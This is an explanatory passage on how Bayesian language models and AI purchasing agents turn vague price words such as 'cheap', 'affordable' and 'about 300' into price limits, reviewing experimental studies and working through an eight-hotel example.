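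This odd result comes from the equal priors. If mid-priced hotels are more common, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 from A to H, the best cut-off moves to €82 and A to C count as cheap. The same change has much less effect on Lassiter and Goodman's model. With α = 4 and a cost of ln 2, D's probability rises only from 0.52 to 0.57.

The last two numbers in Qing and Franke's model are a measure of reliability that works like α and a bonus or penalty for cut-offs that make the word apply to more things, which can differ from word to word. They estimated both from an earlier experiment by Stephanie Solt and Nicole Gotzner with 194 participants, then tested the predictions on 96 new participants. Each participant saw 36 pictures at a time, such as cartoon characters of different heights, and ticked all those they would call "tall". The researchers varied how many pictures there were at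 each height.

The predictions matched the new answers closely for "big", "dark" and "tall", with R² between 0.94 and 0.98 (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). The fit was poorer in places, especially for "tall" in two of the four sets of pictures. The model also needed a penalty for every word to fit the data, so people were stricter than the best average cut-off alone would suggest. The experiment included no price word, and participants could see the whole comparison class, whereas a user who types a request may not know what hotels in the city cost.

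The model also helps explain why "cheap" doesn't mean "free". Qing and Franke show in *Gradable Adjectives, Vagueness and Optimal Language Use* that the best cut-off is at an end of the scale when enough things are there. Many glasses are completely full, but hardly any hotel rooms are free, so a convention that reserved "cheap" for free rooms would almost never be useful.

Enguehard (2018), in *Tying the denotation of “tall” to considerations of utility*, measures informativeness as Lassiter and Goodman do but looks for the cut-off that is best on average. This gives a simpler result, in which the word should apply to a fixed share of the comparison class, equal to exp(−1 − c), where c is the penalty for using the word. With no penalty, the share is 37%, or about three of the eight hotels. With a penalty of ln 2, it is 18%, or one or two hotels.

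The share of items a word covers also depends on what else the speaker could have said. When Enguehard includes the opposite word and the negated forms as alternatives, he finds that "short" should cover the bottom 22% of heights. For prices, "cheap" would then cover about two of the eight hotels, so treating silence as the only alternative is a significant simplification. Schmidt and colleagues found with rectangles that no single percentage suited every set, and a fixed share has the same weakness. Enguehard acknowledges that his result leaves out Kennedy's requirement that the things a word applies to stand out.

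### What hearers learn and what they judge true

The probabilities in these models can be used to predict both what a hotel probably costs if someone calls it cheap and whether it is true that a €110 hotel is cheap. *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention* (Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) compared both kinds of prediction with people's answers.

First, 97 people saw sets of five pictures, such as candles of different heights, and chose the most likely picture in each set. The share of people who chose each picture served as its prior probability. Another 116 people saw the same pictures with a sentence such as "It is tall" and ticked every picture the sentence appropriately described. A further 135 people read that someone had seen a candle and that it was tall, and guessed which of the five it was.

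The researchers used 21 adjectives, none of them about price. Nine were relative, such as "big", "short" and "narrow", and 12 were absolute, such as "full" and "bent". The table gives the R² of Lassiter and Goodman's model.

| Adjectives | What people judge true | What hearers learn |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Absolute, requiring the maximum ("full") | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Absolute, requiring only some amount ("bent") | 0.68 | 0.55 |
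| Relative ("tall") | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Overall, Lassiter and Goodman's model was better at predicting what hearers learn than what they judge true. So was Qing and Franke's, with 0.82 for what hearers learn and 0.60 for truth judgments. But for relative adjectives, the class that includes "cheap", Lassiter and Goodman's model was better at predicting truth judgments, and Qing and Franke's predicted both about equally well, with 0.78 for what hearers learn and 0.76 for truth judgments.

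A purchasing agent mainly needs the judgments of truth. It already knows that hotel E costs €110 and must decide whether that price counts as cheap. What hearers learn about the price from the word "cheap" would matter if the agent didn't know the price, for instance if the user wanted "something like the cheap place my sister stayed in". The model's main trouble with truth came from words like "full", for which the agent can use the end of the scale, so the overall result is less bad for an agent than it sounds.

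However, a good correlation shows only that the predictions rise and fall with people's answers. It doesn't make the hotel probabilities reliable, so we can't conclude that 52% of people would call D cheap. The researchers used α = 3 and a cost parameter of 2, which were among the best of the 110 combinations they tried. With those values, the eight-hotel calculation gives D a probability of 0.18 and B only 0.52. Settings that suit pictures of candles may be quite wrong for hotels, and choosing the right ones would require data on price judgments.

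The philosopher Paul Égré also questions the task itself in *Comments on “Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention”* (2021). He worries that people looking for pictures that a sentence "appropriately describes" may choose typical cases and skip others for which they would still accept the sentence as true. Someone might leave out a very bent nail because the sentence says only "bent". He suggests asking a yes-or-no question about each picture instead. For an agent, the difference between typical and acceptable cases matters most with borderline hotels, which a user might accept as cheap but not consider good examples.

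Xiang and colleagues also inferred cut-offs from the judgments of truth. These cut-offs predicted what hearers learn from relative adjectives less well (R² = 0.58) than the cut-offs in Qing and Franke's model did (R² = 0.78). People may use different cut-offs when judging whether a description is true and when interpreting one, so an agent shouldn't assume that a good guess about the price someone has in mind is also a good price limit.

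### Where the priors come from

Xiang and colleagues also measured priors by asking people to rate with a slider how likely each picture was. The resulting priors were nearly flat, and with them both models failed to reproduce the differences between kinds of adjectives. The hotel example has flat priors too. That failure doesn't apply to it, because it concerns only one adjective, but flat priors make the result depend only on the order of the prices and not on the amounts. If all eight hotels cost between €90 and €97, D would still have a probability of 0.52.

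The choice of comparison class matters even more. Suppose the booking site also lists eight hostels as hotels, all cheaper than A. With equal priors on the 16 prices, A's probability of being cheap falls from 1.00 to 0.37 and D's falls from 0.52 to 0.16. If the site lists only the luxury hotels F, G and H, F's probability rises from 0.20 to 1.00. This model too therefore needs the city's usual prices as its prior. A chapter on vagueness in an online Stanford textbook applies the model to "expensive", using a separate price distribution as the prior for each of five products, including laptops and sweaters.

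The same chapter describes an extension by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues in which the listener also infers the comparison class. Someone who hears that a gymnast is tall probably takes this to mean tall for a gymnast, since few gymnasts are tall compared with people in general. If a basketball player is described as tall, the listener is more likely to compare the player with everyone.

Even with better price data, a purchasing agent would still lack information about the user. Égré argues that whether a car is "expensive" depends on the speaker's actual budget or ideal price as well as on the distribution of prices. He points to a study of "tall" in which men and women applied the word differently, although they probably had similar beliefs about how heights are distributed.

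An agent can put what it knows about the user into P(θ), which Lassiter and Goodman leave flat. If a user has called a €90 hotel cheap, the agent can rule out cut-offs of €55, €70 and €82. With α = 4 and cost ln 2, D's probability then rises from 0.52 to 1.00 and E's from 0.33 to 0.64. This changes E's probability more than raising α from 4 to 10 does. A spending limit works differently, because a user who can't pay more than €80 can't book D even if it is cheap. The agent should apply such a limit directly to the search and use the curve only for the remaining hotels.

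## How language models turn vague words into numbers

The Bayesian models compute a curve for "cheap" from a list of prices, a prior and settings for α and cost. A language model does none of this explicitly. When a purchasing agent searches for cheap hotels, its language model writes a search request that includes a maximum price, perhaps €100. It generates that number the way it generates any other text, by continuing the preceding text in a way its training made likely.

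The number an agent assigns to "cheap" could therefore depend on how people use the word in the training text, other numbers in the conversation, the offers on the screen, or the required answer format. Researchers have some evidence on each, but most of it comes from tasks that don't involve purchases.

### Word use in the training text

A model that has learned from enough text should at least associate "cheap" with price. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert, 2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4, for such associations. It used unfinished phrases such as "warm, if not ..." and counted a success if any of the five most likely completions belonged to the same scale as the first adjective. On three sets of adjectives, GPT-4 succeeded in 54%, 27% and 50% of cases, compared with 29%, 8% and 37% for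 simple phrase counts from Google's Ngram corpus. However, associating "cheap" with price doesn't give the model an amount in euros.

Models also seem to learn typical amounts. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) asked three models how likely a buyer was to find a kettle, a watch or a laptop expensive at a given price. The answers correlated with people's at 0.78 to 0.97. The correlations fell to between 0.37 and 0.53 when the same models had to work out what a speaker meant by a stated price, for instance whether someone who says a kettle cost $10,000 is exaggerating. The models had useful information about prices but didn't apply it reliably. When the researchers put the models' own estimates into a Rational Speech Act model, its predictions correlated with people's answers at more than 0.9.

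The high correlations for "expensive" also come from an easy test. The prices clustered around $50, $500, $1,000, $5,000 and $10,000, with nothing between $51 and $500, so a model could score well even if its cut-off for an expensive kettle was imprecise. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) compares models with 40 people on scales from 0 to 100, including one from cheap to expensive, but positions on that scale aren't prices.

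No published test appears to have checked whether a model adjusts its cut-off for "cheap" or "expensive" to the country, the currency or the user's profile. An agent might set the same limit for a student in Lisbon and a consultant in Zurich, or keep a limit of 100 when the currency changes from euros to Swedish kronor. A test that used only dollars and three products would not reveal either mistake.

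### "Strong" and "weak" in a 2023 test

The first direct comparison of cut-offs was about athletes. In *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model could replace the whole speaker-and-listener calculation and produce the probabilities of different cut-offs in one step. They used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

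The prompt contained a short program describing a game of tug-of-war in which players' strengths average 50, with a standard deviation of 20. It then gave a sentence such as "Jack is strong". The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible translation of the sentence into code: Jack's strength is greater than 0, greater than 10, and so on up to 100. They also had 60 people, 30 in each of two experiments, set the cut-off for each sentence with a slider.

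The model's distribution was significantly similar to people's for every description of strength without a negation, such as "strong" and "very strong", but for only half of the sentences with one, such as "Jack is not weak". The second experiment added comparison classes, with average strengths of 30 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 70 for professionals. The model matched people on 17 of 18 sentences, including some that only implied the class with a phrase like "someone new to the game". This is encouraging for an agent that has to interpret "a cheap luxury hotel" differently from "a cheap hotel".

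A player is "weak" if their strength is below a cut-off. The model tended to set this cut-off too high, so the word covered too many players. The model matched people's interpretations only on the control sentence, "Jack has at most average strength", which isn't vague.

"Cheap", "near" and "soon" are low-end words too. If a purchasing agent made the same mistake, its price limit would be too high, its radius too wide and its deadline too late. Suppose a user's cut-off for "cheap" is €100 and the agent sets it at €120. Hotel E, at €110, is now within the limit, and an agent that books the nearest hotel within its limits will choose E instead of D. The user pays €15 more per night for a room they wouldn't call cheap.

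The result may not apply directly to hotels. The prompt supplied the distribution of strengths, whereas an agent may have to set a price limit before it has seen any prices. The researchers also scaled the model's probabilities using a setting fitted to people's answers on the other sentences, which helped the model reproduce the width of the human distributions. Finally, the program named its variable "strength", so "weak" meant a low value of that variable. "Cheap" similarly means a low price, but a field labelled "maximum price" might make the direction clearer.

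### Probability words in newer models

The closest newer test of low-end words concerns probability, where "unlikely" picks out small values as "cheap" does for price. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 such expressions. Each model answered ten times per expression with a number from 0 to 100. The human benchmark combined 20 older studies.

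The models kept the expressions in the right order, and nearly all of them put "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" where people do. They put the other expressions too high, at both ends of the scale. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The models overestimated "unlikely" and "improbable" more than "likely" and "probable", but only by 2.1 percentage points on average (median 0.9). Petridis and colleagues call this difference suggestive, and it was no longer significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

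So the error is in the same direction as the one Lipkin and colleagues found for "weak", but it is much smaller and may not be specific to low-end words. The tasks also differ, since the 20% a model gives for "unlikely" is a typical value, and the cut-off below which an event counts as unlikely could be higher. "Unlikely" and "improbable" also contain a negative prefix, which "cheap" does not, so they may behave more like "not strong" than like "weak". It is still unclear whether current models set the cut-off for "cheap" too high.

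Petridis and colleagues also found that people's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to almost 96. The models came closer to placing the two words at equal distances from the middle of the scale. This would be a poor way to derive "cheap" from "expensive", because hotel prices are rarely distributed symmetrically.

Some models also mixed up the ends of the scale. In at least one trial, GPT-5.4 nano, a very small model, wrote that "impossible" meant a 90% chance. A purchasing agent that made this kind of error could enter the user's maximum price as a minimum.

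A model may also give a word one value when asked for its meaning and another when using it. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the mean probabilities of phrases that models used with two sets of exam questions. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on medical questions, the mean was 0.997 for "likely" but 0.008 for "highly likely". For GPT-4o on science questions, it was 0.000 for "likely" and 0.355 for "very likely". Both models are old, but the figures are a reason to test an agent on actual searches as well as ask it what "cheap" means.

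### Ten intensity words and a starting value

After an agent turns a vague word into a number, it has to act on that number. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, studied this step with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The model had to divide a job's working time among three activities whose shares added up to 100%. Given an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation", it had to call a software tool with the new share. Tabach tested ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", in 6,620 runs.

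When the instruction didn't mention the current share, the ten words produced only five different median shares. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to a share of 50% in every run at the lowest temperature (the setting that controls randomness). "Drastically" and "dramatically" both led to 70%. Stronger words generally led to higher shares, with a rank correlation of 0.845 between a word's intended strength and the share. But "moderately" led to 45%, less than "slightly". Tabach suggests the model may have read it as advice to keep things moderate.

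In most runs, the instruction also stated the current share. The table gives the results at the lowest temperature.

| Starting share | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% or 5% | Stronger words led to shares about 40 points higher than weaker words |
| 50% | The difference shrank to 5 points |
| 75% | All ten words had a median of 80% |
| 89% | The model made no change in 121 of 300 runs |

Tabach measured how much of the variation in the ranked results the starting share and the word could each explain. Overall, the starting share mattered far more, scoring 0.782 against 0.079 for the word. These two scores come from separate tests, so they are not parts of one total. For starting shares of up to 25%, the word mattered more, scoring 0.653 against 0.125.

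Some of this effect is unavoidable, because the study measured the new share, and any increase from 75% ends above 75% whatever the word. Even a person who understood every word perfectly would give answers that depended heavily on the starting share. The compression is harder to excuse. A user who changes "slightly" to "considerably" presumably wants a different result, but from a start of 75% the typical result was the same for both words.

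Near the limit, the choice of word affected whether the model made a change. At 89%, "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never led to a change in 30 runs each, and "dramatically" did so once. The usual response was that the shares had to add up to 100%, although 11 points were available. "Drastically" led to a change in 28 of 30 runs, with a median of 91.2%, and the weaker words always led to small increases. A comparable purchasing agent might find a hotel for "slightly cheaper" but return nothing for "considerably cheaper", even when a modest saving was possible.

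More randomness didn't restore the distinctions between words. At a temperature of 0.7, there were six different medians instead of five, and the model still made no change in 103 of the 300 runs that started at 89%.

Tabach offers several explanations for the frequent choice of 50%. The figure may be common in training text, training on human feedback may reward moderate answers, or 50% may be the least committal choice. The experiment tested none of these. Every instruction also contained an intensity word, so 50% could be the model's answer to any request for "more time". Numbers in the prompt may also influence the result. Tabach noticed by eye, but did not formally test, that round starting shares tended to produce round results and irregular ones such as 18% or 53% produced irregular changes. If this carries over to prices, a user who mentions having paid €87 last time may get a less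 rounded limit than one who mentions €90.

The study covers one model, one artificial task and only requests for an increase, whereas "slightly cheaper" is a request for a decrease. It also doesn't compare the model with people, who might treat "slightly" and "marginally" as the same instruction too. If they do, the model would be reflecting ordinary English.

### The options on screen and the form of the answer

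An agent asked for a "cheap" hotel may have to enter a price limit in a filter, judge whether one hotel is cheap, or pick from a list. A model with a stable cut-off for "cheap" would answer consistently in all three tasks, but a study of words such as "few" and "many" casts doubt on whether models have such cut-offs.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025), in *VAQUUM*, collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people who looked at 1,089 photographs of between 2 and 100 objects. The participants used a slider to rate how accurate statements like "There are many apples in the image" were. As the number of objects rose, people rated "many" and "a lot of" higher and "few" and "a few" lower. The researchers then tested five models that accept both images and text, in three ways:

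- They measured how probable each statement was as the model's own description of the amount.
- They asked the model to rate each statement from 0 to 100.
- They showed all the statements at once and had the model choose the most accurate.

The models' answers depended on how they were tested. When the models rated statements, most scores fell at or near 0 or 100, as if the words had no borderline cases. Two of the three models that gave usable ratings accepted "some" for any number of objects. In the multiple-choice test, however, "some" became less likely as the number rose. The model Molmo did not distinguish between the words in its own descriptions but did when it could compare the statements side by side.

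In the rating task, the models rarely accepted "few", the low-end word in this set. This failure differs from setting a cut-off too high, so an agent's developers cannot apply a single correction to all low-end words.

These models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may be more consistent. But Petridis and colleagues found that the form of the answer still matters in current models. When they asked for a short explanation along with the number, most models' answers varied less from one run to the next, but answers from different models differed more.

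A purchasing agent would then filter at €100 and hide hotel E, even though it would have called E cheap if it had seen all eight hotels together. Wong and colleagues make this plausible but don't show it for prices. The effect of the tool call itself is more speculative. Claude Haiku 4.5 always had to act through a tool in Tabach's experiment, so we can't tell whether it would have chosen other numbers in an ordinary sentence.

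### One answer where people give many

Most of these comparisons use averages, but a model can match people's average answer without matching how much their answers vary. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) found this with 17 probability words in English and Chinese. The answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied less than people's and, for some expressions, such as "highly unlikely", did not vary at all.

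Newer models' answers still vary less than people's. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 models the same tasks as the human participants in 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning. When the researchers repeated a question at a setting that allowed random variation, GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability found among people, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus.

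In one experiment, a man buys a laptop, and when a friend asks whether it was expensive, he says, "It cost $51." Participants gave each of ten possible prices a probability from 0 to 100%, and the researchers rescaled each person's ratings to add up to 100%. The 66 people put only about 19% on $51 and spread most of the rest over prices from $50 to $1,001, since a laptop rarely costs so little. Gemini 3.1 Pro put 100% on $51 in every run, and GPT-5.2 put about 80% on it. Wu and colleagues selected this example because the disagreement was severe, so it isn't typical. Also, when a user states a price limit, an agent should usually take it literally. But the example shows that a model can put most or all of its probability on one reading when people see several.

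Getting €100 from the agent ten times in a row shows that the model is consistent, not that users agree about what "cheap" means. Consulting a second model may not help much either, because Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well and badly on the same experiments.

Asking the model directly how a group of people would answer works better than running it repeatedly. Wu and colleagues measured the distance between predicted and real distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on text experiments, the median distance was 0.29 with repeated runs and 0.11 with predicted distributions. The model evidently had information about the spread of answers that its single answers left out. The experiments covered many kinds of reasoning, so they don't establish how well a model would predict the spread for "cheap".

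Giving a single number is not in itself a mistake. Each participant in Lipkin and colleagues' study also gave one cut-off per sentence, and the spread appeared only when the researchers combined their answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give several reasons to worry more when a model does it. The same model answers a huge number of people, so any tendency in how it reads a word is repeated many times. If a thousand hotel clerks each guessed what "cheap" meant, their errors would partly differ, but a thousand agents running on one model may all draw the line at €100. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also say that people are more likely to treat a model's polished answer as final, whereas they might treat another person's opinion as a starting point for discussion.

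### Ten users and one limit

Ten hypothetical users each ask for a cheap hotel near the center. Their cut-offs for "cheap" are €60, €75, €85, €90, €100, €100, €115, €120, €135 and €170. The following table shows how many of them would call each hotel cheap.

| Hotel | Price per night | Users who would call it cheap |
|---|---|---|
| A | €55 | 10 |
| B | €70 | 9 |
| C | €82 | 8 |
| D | €95 | 6 |
| E | €110 | 4 |
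| F | €130 | 2 |
| G | €165 | 1 |
| H | €240 | 0 |

An agent sets a limit of €100 for all ten users, takes "near" to mean within 2 km and books D, the nearest hotel that passes. Four of the users don't consider D cheap. Another four would also have accepted E, which is closer to the center, but the filter removed it before anyone could compare the two. Only two users have a cut-off of €100, even though that is the group's median. A study that compared the model with people's median answer would give it a perfect score.

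If the agent had an estimate of the whole spread, it could see that C is a safer choice than D. C is within the same radius and costs €13 less, and eight of the ten users would call it cheap. The agent could also see that users disagree most about D and E, so information about the particular user would help most with those hotels. The spread can't provide that information because it describes the group, not the user who is asking.

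## Price words: from "cheap" and "about 300" to a price limit

An agent with information about how much users differ over "cheap" still has to turn the word into an instruction that a search system can carry out. It can do this in several ways, and the choice of method can affect the booking as much as the choice of number. A request for a room at "about €100" gives a number, but the agent still has to decide how far above or below it the price may be.

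### Five ways to carry out "cheap"

One older method uses price labels instead of numbers. *MultiWOZ* (2018) is a large collection of written conversations between customers and a booking assistant, both played by people. Customers can narrow a search by price range, which the database stores as "cheap", "moderate" or "expensive". A request for a cheap hotel retrieves every hotel labelled "cheap", so the cut-off is whatever the person who assigned the labels had in mind.

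These conversations reveal little about how people use the word "cheap". *ConvLab-3* (2022), a toolkit for building dialogue systems, reproduces one in which the customer's written instructions already say that the hotel "should be in the cheap price range", and the customer then asks for a "cheap price range". Early work with language models kept the same scheme. In a prompt from *Are LLMs All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?* (2023), the correct way to record "I want a cheap place to stay" is the price range "cheap", so the model only has to copy the word.

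The table compares labels with four other methods. The settings are examples.

| Method | Example setting | Result for the eight hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | Someone has labelled A to C "cheap" | A to C pass |
| Percentile of current results | Cheapest quarter | A and B pass |
| Hard maximum | €100 | A to D pass |
| Sorting by price | None | A comes first and H last, and all eight stay |
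| Gradual penalty | Score of 1 up to €100, falling evenly to 0 at €150 | A to D score 1, E 0.8, F 0.4, G and H 0 |

A fixed label doesn't change with the price. If C doubles its rate to €164 for a busy weekend, it is still labelled "cheap". Like the other statistical rules, a percentile is calculated from the current results, so it always classes something as cheap, even if every result is expensive.

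A hard maximum is the easiest of the five for a user to understand and to check against the receipt, but it treats a room at €101 the same as one at €240. Sorting needs no cut-off, but an agent that takes the first result has replaced "cheap" with "cheapest". The gradual penalty keeps E as an option with a small disadvantage, which fits a word with borderline cases better than a sharp limit does. However, it needs more settings, because somebody has to choose where the penalty starts, where it ends and how much weight it gets relative to distance.

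### "Cheapest", "affordable" and "good value"

"Cheapest" has no borderline cases among the eight hotels, because the price list shows that A costs the least. Yet *MultiWOZ 2.3* (2020), the corrected version of the booking dialogues, converts "cheaper", "cheapest" and "inexpensive" to "cheap". With the labels in the table, a customer who asked for the cheapest hotel could end up in C and pay €27 more than necessary. The same rules convert "free" parking to "yes", which discards the customer's clear condition that parking be free.

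"Affordable" depends on what the user can spend. G, at €165, is affordable for someone with a €200 travel allowance, though few people would call it cheap for this city. Someone with €50 can't afford even A, the cheapest hotel on the list. An agent can estimate a cut-off for "cheap" from market prices, but for "affordable" it needs to know something about the user.

Developers can easily overlook a word like "affordable" when a request also states a price limit. *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER* (Xue, Liu and Hu, 2026) describes models trained to reorder product search results, and one of its tests checks whether they keep to a budget. In a sample record, the shopper wants an "affordable" black hoodie "under $40". The record gives the budget as 40, so a hoodie at $34.99 ranks above one at $90. Every query in this test states a numeric limit, so the models never have to work out a price from "affordable"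 alone.

The word "affordable" also doesn't make the limit any stricter, since a hoodie at $39.99 would pass too. That may lose part of the request, because by the reasoning of the Bayesian models, a shopper who types "affordable" as well as a limit probably means something by it, perhaps that they prefer prices well below $40. An agent asked for "an affordable hotel under €150" could treat €150 as a hard maximum and use "affordable" as a reason to prefer D or E to F.

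"Good value" compares price with quality, so no price limit can express it. Distance is the only measure of quality in the list of eight hotels. On distance alone, H looks like poor value, because it costs €75 more than G and is 200 metres closer, while F costs only €20 more than E and is 300 metres closer. A real agent would also need reviews, room size and cancellation terms. Sorting by price would be a poor substitute, because a low price may result from low quality.

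### How far "about 300" stretches

*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at the Chinese retailer JD.com, tests whether agents can assemble a basket of products that belong together, such as a phone and its accessories, within a budget. The benchmark needed an exact meaning for "about N yuan", so the researchers showed 35 people shopping requests with a target amount and asked for the lowest and highest final payments that would still be "about" that amount. The median answers were 17% below the target and 13% above it, which gives a range of 249 to 339 yuan for a target of 300.

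The benchmark uses a simpler, symmetrical band of 15%. If p is the final price of a basket that the researchers know to be available, the accepted range runs

from p − max(0.15p, 5) to p + max(0.15p, 5),

with both ends rounded outward to natural amounts. In their example, p is 298.14 yuan, the request says "around 300", and any payment from 250 to 350 is acceptable. Rounding has made the band slightly wider than 15%. The upper end is now 11 yuan above what the median respondent would allow, while the lower end is almost exactly where that respondent put it.

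This payment is the final amount, after coupons and delivery fees. A hotel agent also has to choose between the base price and the total.

For hotels, "about €100" would mean €85 to €115, so D and E qualify. The survey's medians would give €83 to €113 and select the same two hotels. C, at €82, is €3 below the first range and €1 below the second.

Agents handled approximate prices badly. Li and colleagues tested 11 models, each with and without extended reasoning, on requests that gave a maximum, an explicit range or an approximate target ("around N"). The final payment was acceptable in 85% of cases with a maximum and 87% with an explicit range, but in only 49% with an approximate target. In 36% of the approximate-target cases, the agent spent less than the lower end of the acceptable band.

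The agents succeeded with explicit ranges, which suggests that they could meet a minimum when the request stated one. The researchers calculated the bands for ranges and approximate targets in the same way and effectively assigned the wording at random, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the different results. They conclude that agents often treat "around N" as an upper limit.

### Can an agent spend too little?

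Li and colleagues count a payment below the band as a failure. They argue that an approximate amount indicates a level of spending, and that a much cheaper basket may contain fewer items or lower-quality goods. This is plausible for a basket, since 180 yuan's worth of food may well be too little for a group meal budgeted at about 300 yuan.

The survey supports the lower limit less than it seems. Respondents judged which payments count as "about" 300 yuan, not which payments would disappoint a buyer. Someone can deny that 200 is about 300 and still be happy to pay 200 for the same goods. Half of the respondents also allowed a deviation of at least 17% below the target, so the benchmark rejects some payments that would have satisfied them.

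Whether a cheaper hotel room is suitable depends on what it lacks. If a user asks for a room at about €100 and C matches D in everything but distance, C's price of €82 is no reason to exclude it. But if C has much worse reviews, the user's figure is evidence that they expected something better. An agent can therefore treat the lower end of the band as a prompt to check quality and the upper end as a spending limit.

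"Cheap" has no lower price limit. A, at €55, may be too far away or too shabby for the user, but its price can't be too low to count as cheap.

### Round and exaggerated prices

An amount can be approximate even without "about". When someone says what a kettle cost, people tend to take $50 as approximate and $48 as exact. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether language models make this distinction. For each stated price, they compared the probability of that exact price with the probability of prices up to $3 away. People leaned slightly toward the exact reading for sharp prices such as $48. The three models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, showed a large effect in the opposite direction, toward the exact reading for round prices such as $50.

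An agent with this tendency might look for a "€100 room", find none at exactly that price and overlook D at €95. It might also apply the limit too loosely when a user has worked out that exactly €97 is left in the travel budget.

The models also took exaggerations too literally. As the stated price rose, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became steadily more likely to treat it as an exaggeration. A user who writes "I'm not paying a thousand euros for a bed" is complaining about prices in general, but if an agent enters €1,000 as the maximum, it won't rule out any of the eight hotels.

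The models' answers matched people's more closely when the researchers added a worked example about ordinary prices to the prompt, in which a toaster supposedly costs $1,000 although toasters usually cost about $50. The correlations with people's answers, at most 0.53 without the example, rose to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.60 for Claude and 0.77 for Gemini. These models date from 2024, and the test concerned reports of past purchases. However, giving an agent the city's usual prices before it interprets an amount takes little effort, and the agent needs those prices to interpret "cheap" anyway.

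### How strongly models react to price

Once a filter has removed some hotels, the model may choose among the rest, and its own sensitivity to price then affects the booking. Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, measured this sensitivity in models that played supermarket shoppers. Each model saw a picture of a shelf with 12 products and chose one to buy. The price tags showed 0.8, 1 or 1.25 times the list price, chosen at random. One version of the prompt described the model only as a shopper, and the other added that it was "on a tight budget".

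The table gives the price elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in how often the model chooses a product when its price rises by 1%.

| Model | No budget mentioned | "On a tight budget" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | +0.08 | −2.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.05 | −2.69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.36 | −5.64 |

Without a budget, none of the three elasticities differed reliably from zero. The models could read the prices, since they found the product with a given price on at least 99% of shelves. They ignored prices when choosing, but four words in the prompt were enough to change this.

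Kim and colleagues point out that two of the budget figures are close to −2.62, the average of 1,851 elasticities from published studies of brand sales. But that average covers shoppers in general. People on a tight budget presumably react more strongly to price, so the match doesn't show that the models imitate them well. In another test, the shelf held two copies of the same product, one at 0.8 and one at 1.25 times the list price. When Qwen3.8-Flash, acting as a budget shopper, chose between them, it took the cheaper one only 58.7% of the time. A person who noticed both prices would hardly ever pay more for an identical pack.

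These results apply only indirectly to purchasing agents, because the models imitated shoppers instead of buying for a user, and "on a tight budget" describes a person, while "cheap" describes a product. They still suggest that "cheap" could have very different effects in different models, even if all of them accept the same price limit.

*PriceBench* (2026) is closer to the hotel request. Its models acted as booking agents and chose between two or three offers based on 179 real New York hotels. The estimated effect of the logarithm of price on their choices ranged from −7.02 for GPT-5.4 to −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. Under a standard model of choice, if two hotels cost €95 and €110 and were otherwise identical, GPT-5.4 would pick the cheaper one about 74% of the time and the Qwen model about 51%. The price difference between D and E would therefore barely affect the choice of an agent built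 on the Qwen model.

Training can also make a model favor low prices too strongly. The budget test by Xue and colleagues has two kinds of product pairs. In the first, only one product is within the stated budget. In the second, both are, and the more expensive one is the better match for another reason. A model that always picked the cheaper product would score 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second.

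| Model | One product within budget | Both within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model before training on shopping preferences | 75.4% | 83.5% |
| The same model after training | 93.0% | 69.9% |

The training taught the model to favour cheaper products, which helped when one of the two products was over budget and hurt when neither was. A much smaller model trained specifically on the budget rule did best, with 94.7% overall. The researchers add that a hard filter may still be the best general solution. This is a good reason for a purchasing agent to enforce a stated maximum in ordinary code and let the model choose only among the remaining hotels.

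### Cheap for the city or cheap for the center

The user asked for a hotel that is both cheap and near the center, and these wishes conflict in real cities too. Deshmukh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Assessing the Role of Green Premium and Localized Price Spillovers*, analyzed 857 budget hotels around Delhi. They describe convenient location as a main factor in hotel prices and find that metro access raises prices.

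"A cheap hotel near the center" can mean a hotel near the center that is cheap by the standards of the city, or one that is cheap by the standards of central hotels. If "cheap" means below the median price, the two readings give different results.

| Hotels compared on price | Median price | Hotels below the median |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | €102.50 | A to D |
| Within 1.5 km (D to H) | €130 | D and E |
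| Within 1 km (E to H) | €147.50 | E and F |

If "near" means within 1.5 km, D and E are cheap for central hotels, but only D is also cheap for the city. D is the safest choice because it satisfies both readings of "cheap". If "near" means within 1 km, E and F are cheap for central hotels, but no hotel in that range is cheap for the city. The agent then has to choose a reading, and the user's purpose may help. Someone with an early meeting in the center probably wants the best price there, while someone with little money probably cares about prices across the city.

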